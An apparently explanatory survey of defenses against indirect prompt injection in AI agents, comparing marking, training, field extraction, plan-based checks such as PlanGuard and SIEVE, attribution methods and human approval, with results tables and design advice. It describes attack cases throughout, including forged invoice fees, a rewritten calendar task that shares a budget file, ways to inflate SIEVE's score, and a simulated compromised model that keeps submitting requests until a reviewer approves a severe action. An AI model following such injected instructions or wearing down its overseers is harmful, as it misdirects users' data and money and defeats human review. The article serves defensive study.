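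Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program whose tests fail after a library upgrade. In the new version, `parse_day` is called `parse_date` and takes its two arguments in the opposite order.

| Step | Planner that reads results | Planner that sees only variable names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests | Runs the tests |
| 2 | Reads that line 40 of `invoice.py` calls `parse_day`, which no longer exists, and opens the library's release notes | Sees `#run_tests_0`, which identifies neither the file nor the function |
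| 3 | Reads about the new name and the swapped arguments, and edits line 40 | Has no basis for an edit |
| 4 | Runs the tests again and finds a second error in another file | |

Restricted answers solve only part of the second planner's problem. The quarantined model could pick the failing file from a trusted list of the program's files. But the planner can't list every possible new function name, and it is unlikely to have the quarantined model check whether the arguments were swapped. The planner could instead have the quarantined model write the repaired line, then pass that line to the editing tool without reading it. This would keep untrusted text out of the planner's context, but a model that an attacker may control would be writing code for the agent to run in the next test.

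Labels solve the problem when the test output and release notes come from trusted authors, because the controller can then show both to the planner, but they don't help when strangers wrote part of the text.

Research tasks have the same problem. An agent that finds two conflicting dates for an event has to notice the conflict before it can look for a third source. A plan written in advance can include a test for conflicting dates, but not for every surprise a page might contain.

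Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow a document, such as the setup instructions for a program. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defenses they surveyed either can't complete tasks that depend on the data or need a person's help to do so. The 34 include every surveyed defense that marks or filters text, even though those defenses leave the text in the history. A defense that makes the planner ignore every instruction in a tool result also makes it ignore the setup instructions. Keeping the shared history is therefore worth the risk only if the defense still lets the planner use it.

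### Marking data as untrusted

The simplest defense puts markers around each tool result and tells the planner not to obey anything between them. A well-known version, spotlighting, reportedly cut attack success on GPT models from over 50% to under 2% against a fixed set of attacks. But in later tests by Wang and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, markers added very little security, though they left task completion almost unchanged.

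Agents already mark tool results by placing them in tool messages, which OpenAI's published rules for its models give no authority. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested whether this placement protects a model that grades other models' answers. They put each answer either in the user's message or in the result of a mock tool call. An attacking model wrote a text meant to win a good grade and revised it over seven rounds, using its success rate as feedback. It did this separately for each layout, so the attacks adapted to the defense.

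Putting the answer to be graded in a tool message often made attacks more successful. When GPT-5.4 graded school mathematics, attacks succeeded 28% of the time with everything in the user's message and 60% with the answer in a tool message. Across 60 comparisons covering seven models and three grading tasks, the tool layout was clearly more vulnerable in 29 and clearly less vulnerable in one. On the mathematics task, a warning in the system message lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 43% to 2%, but with the tool layout and the same kind of warning, the rate was 63%. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn in training to treat tools as reliable sources of fact, so a false claim that an answer "has been verified" is more credible in a tool message.

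These were grading tasks, and an agent choosing tools may behave differently. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the mathematics attacks against GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned on, the attacks' success rate in the tool layout fell from 97% to 27%, though they had not adapted the attacks to that setting.

### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

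Training can teach a model to separate instructions from data. *AgentSys* (2026) describes three such methods, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign. Their training examples put the user's instruction in one slot and data in another, and some of the data contains injected instructions. The model learns to follow the instruction in the first slot and ignore any in the second. SecAlign does this through preference optimization, which trains the model to favor a response that answers the user's request over one that answers the injected instruction.

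A model trained to resist injection needs no extra calls while the agent runs, so the planner can read everything without slowing down. But only someone who can retrain the model can use this defense, and each new base model has to be trained again. *AgentSys* also warns that agents depend on a model's ability to follow instructions, and that improving this ability tends to make the model more susceptible to injection.

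Documents that the user wants the agent to follow pose a further difficulty. Gros and Gleave distinguish "executable" tool results, such as a to-do list the user has asked the agent to complete, from results that should serve only as data. Current message roles don't record this difference. A model trained to ignore all instructions in data would refuse to carry out the to-do list, while a model trained to make exceptions has to judge which instructions the user meant to authorize.

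### Extracting only the needed fields

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defense that limits what an attacker can add to the planner's history. Before a tool runs, a language model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. After the tool returns, the model extracts the matching values, and only those enter the history. If the planner needs an email address, for example, the notes stored beside it are left out.

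When a task needs a long text, such as the body of an email, a second module gives it to a model and checks whether the text triggers a tool call. If it does, the model removes the words responsible, and the planner receives the rest.

The planner can adapt to the extracted values, which it couldn't do with only a variable name. But it misses any information it didn't expect, such as a note that the address is out of date. The protection is also weaker than with the restricted answers described earlier, because it relies on a language model that has read the attack, rather than ordinary software, to apply the format rules.

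Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a false value in the right format, so it wouldn't prevent the wrong-address attack on the earlier Bob task.

### Comparing calls with a plan made in isolation

A controller can let the planner read everything and then check each proposed call against a plan that the attacker couldn't influence. In Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, a separate model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions and lists the calls that the task should need. The agent works as usual, and the system compares each call with the list:

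1. If the tool and its arguments match an entry exactly, the call runs.
2. If the tool isn't on the list, the system blocks the call.
3. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another language model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "last week" written in two ways.

Adding the third step reduced the system's false alarm rate on harmless cases from 27% to 1% in one part of the test and from 38% to 3% in the other.

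But an attacker would also target the third step, because the judging model sees the agent's stated reasoning, which an injection can influence. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to deceive the judge through a tool's arguments, but they didn't test this. They also concede that for a request like "Pay the bill in the email", the isolated plan can confirm that a payment is expected but not which account should receive it. The second step blocks every tool that the isolated plan left out, so the agent can't respond to something unexpected with a new kind of action.

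Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, try to keep that freedom. Their system turns the request into a graph of expected calls and records where each argument should come from: a value in the request, a named field in an earlier result, or an earlier result as a whole. Ordinary software approves a call that matches the graph exactly. Anything else gets a score between 0 and 1:

*S* = 0.1 · relevance + 0.7 · contribution + 0.1 · source + 0.1 · (1 − risk)

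Relevance measures how similar the agent's justification is to the request. Contribution is a language model's estimate of whether the task needs the call, and the last two terms reflect how reliable the source is and how dangerous the tool is. The system runs the call if *S* is at least 0.8, blocks it if *S* is 0.5 or less, and asks the user otherwise.

With these weights, most of the decision depends on a model that reads the untrusted history. A money transfer has the maximum risk of 1, but this lowers the score by only 0.1. If an injection causes the judging model to give a contribution of 1, then a relevance of 0.7 and a source score of 0.5 bring the total to 0.82, and the transfer runs without asking the user. A developer could avoid this by requiring approval for such tools regardless of the score.

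*ActGuard* (2026) looks only one step ahead. Each time the agent chooses a call, it also predicts which tools might reasonably come next. The system uses that prediction to audit the next call, but doesn't treat it as a strict list. The agent makes the prediction before it reads the next result, so an injection in that result can't have shaped the prediction. But an injection in an earlier result could have, because that result is already in the history.

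### Estimating what caused a call

The last group of defenses examines why the planner proposed a call. *AttriGuard* (2026) argues against looking for suspicious text, because an attacker can phrase an instruction as an ordinary workflow. It alters the tool results, runs the agent again and checks whether the same call still has support. MELON, an older system, instead hides the user's request and reruns the agent. If the same call appears anyway, the tool results probably caused it.

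In simplified form, the influence of a tool result *r* on a call *c* is the change in the call's probability when *r* is missing from the history *h*:

*M*(*c* | *h*) − *M*(*c* | *h* without *r*)

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) objects that such signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, so the invoice's influence on the correct payment is close to 1. Its influence on the payment of a false "service fee" that an attacker adds to it may be just as high. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the user allowed the invoice to determine.

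Rerunning the agent is also slow. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MELON took almost twice as long as an unprotected agent and used more than twice as many input tokens.

### How the defenses performed

The table gives the main results on agents. The first two rows come from Yu and colleagues and show results under the strongest of their three attacks. Liang and colleagues ran the MELON test. The last two rows average results across four attacks.

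| Defense | Model and benchmark | Attack success, without and with the defense | Harmless tasks completed, without and with | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around tool results | gpt-oss-120b, AgentDojo | 26.5%, 23.3% | 61.9%, 70.1% | No |
| Field extraction and trigger check | gpt-oss-120b, AgentDojo | 26.5%, 0.5% | 61.9%, 48.5% | No |
| PlanGuard | DeepSeek-V3.2, InjecAgent | 72.8%, 0% | Not reported; 1.5% false alarms | No |
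| SIEVE | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentLure | 33.1%, 5.9% | 100%, 97.5% | In a second test, once per attack: 7.5% succeeded |
| SIEVE | DeepSeek-V3.1, AgentDojo | 12.0%, 0.3% | 89.7%, 87.6% | No |
| MELON | DeepSeek-V3.1, AgentDojo | 12.0%, 0.2% | 89.7%, 72.2% | No |

PlanGuard had a zero attack success rate even though Gong and Deng instructed the agent to obey any command in a tool result. But InjecAgent's 62 attacker tools are separate from the 17 tools for its user tasks, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that misuse a tool the request needs.

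SIEVE has the best balance of security and completed tasks. On AgentLure, which was built for tasks in which the agent must take its actions from the data, a more rigid defense called IPIGuard allowed only 2.8% of attacks but completed only 42.5% of harmless tasks. However, SIEVE's adaptive test was mild. Another model rewrote each injection once, with access to SIEVE's scoring rules but no chance to revise it based on the result. The number of successful attacks rose from 19 to 24 out of 320.

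In each of the first 19, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the agent was supposed to complete the action item in a calendar event, which the attacker had changed to sharing a budget file with an outsider. The agent's records contained nothing that could reveal the change. Letting the planner follow instructions in documents is one of the best reasons to keep a shared history, but it is also where SIEVE failed. A signature from the document's real author would help, as would a check by someone who knows what the document should contain. Hiding the document from the planner and then endorsing it would leave the user with the same problem.

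Wang and colleagues found a related weakness in defenses that keep the history. Some of them stopped nearly all attacks that called a forbidden tool, but none reliably stopped attacks that changed an argument, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting call was one the user had allowed.

Low attack success rates measured against fixed attacks deserve caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including marking and training methods. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

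### When a defense without a guarantee is enough

A defense that sometimes fails can still be worth having if failure is cheap. Suppose each hostile email has an independent 7.5% chance of success. An attacker who sends 20 of them then succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.925²⁰ ≈ 79%

This rate may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters into folders, since the user can move a message back, but accepting it for an agent that pays invoices would be reckless.

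Such a defense can also support a stricter one. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared prompt-based defenses with a monitor, written as ordinary software, that allows only calls the user's request authorizes. They ran fixed attacks on two small open models. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%. Without the monitor, marking combined with an attack detector reduced the attacks' success rate from 67% to 12% on the smaller model and from 86% to zero on the larger one.

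In simulations of the combined layers, adding marking and a detector to the monitor lowered the success rate of a single attack from about 4% to 0.3%, but also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by about five percentage points. When the attacker fully controlled the model, 23% of attacks succeeded with or without this extra layer. The successful attacks were low-severity actions, such as writing a false report. When the simulation removed the monitor and relied on a human reviewer, the compromised model kept submitting requests until the reviewer approved a severe action. A limit on the number of requests per task would prevent that. These results depend on assumed error rates for the reviewer and the model, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

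A second layer of defense is useful even when the planner sees only variable names, because the quarantined model still reads hostile text that can make it return a false summary. Xiang and colleagues argue that it is easier to make a model robust for a narrow task with structured inputs than for an agent that may read and do anything. A quarantined model that only extracts dates is a good candidate for robustness training.

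### Choosing a design

Nobody has tested all these designs side by side, so the table offers starting points for a developer's own tests. The stakes depend on the most harm the agent could do without approval, including by leaking data.

| Stakes | Data-dependent tasks | Sources | Person available to approve | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and easy to undo | Any share | Any | Not needed | Shared history, with a trained model and marking |
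| High | Any share | All trusted | Yes or no | Shared history, with label checks in case an untrusted source appears |
| High | Few | Some untrusted | No | Hidden data; refuse consequential calls whose key arguments are untrusted |
| High | Few | Some untrusted | Yes | Hidden data; ask about untrusted recipients, accounts and amounts |
| High | Many | Some untrusted | Yes | Hidden data with inspection and endorsement, or a shared history with label checks if the model handles variables badly |
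| High | Many | Some untrusted | No | Two agents: one reads freely without consequential tools, and the other acts on restricted answers |

**Email assistant.** Anyone can send email to the mailbox, the agent can send private data to strangers, and most office requests in AgentDojo don't require the planner to make decisions based on text hidden from it. The user is usually present, so the fourth row fits. The agent can forward, file and summarize email through variables, and ask the user before it writes to an address found in a message. If the user wants to discuss a long thread in detail, the controller can open a separate conversation in which the planner reads the thread but has no tools. To send a reply, the user can then return to the main conversation, which still contains only variable names.

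**Coding agent.** Debugging is heavily data-dependent, and a bad change can reach many customers, so the fifth row applies while a developer is at work. A mixed design can put the company's own code and test output in the shared history and keep bug reports from outsiders in variables until someone endorses them. Test output can quote third-party code, so the agent should work in an isolated copy of the project with no passwords or open internet connection.

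A developer should approve every new package and review the code before it joins the main program. Xiang and colleagues give the example of untrusted text that recommends a malicious package that looks relevant. People fall for such recommendations too, and even a perfect model might need human judgment or a company rule to decide. Another model can screen proposed changes first, if it sees a short structured description, such as the package's name and version, rather than the text that recommended it. If no developer is available overnight, the agent can leave its changes unmerged until morning.

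**Web researcher.** Almost every page the agent reads is untrusted, and each search depends on what the last one found. If the agent can only read public pages and write a report for the user, the first row fits, and a shared history lets it follow leads and compare sources. Giving the same agent access to company files would make an injection more dangerous, because it could make the agent leak private text by putting it in a web address and opening that address.

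A task that needs both web search and private files can be split between two agents. The first searches the web with a shared history and has no access to the private files. The controller stores the first agent's report in a variable, and a second agent, which has no web access, asks a quarantined model to compare the report with the company's files. A hostile page can still put a false claim in the report, so the first agent should link each claim to its source, and the user should check any claim that an important decision depends on.
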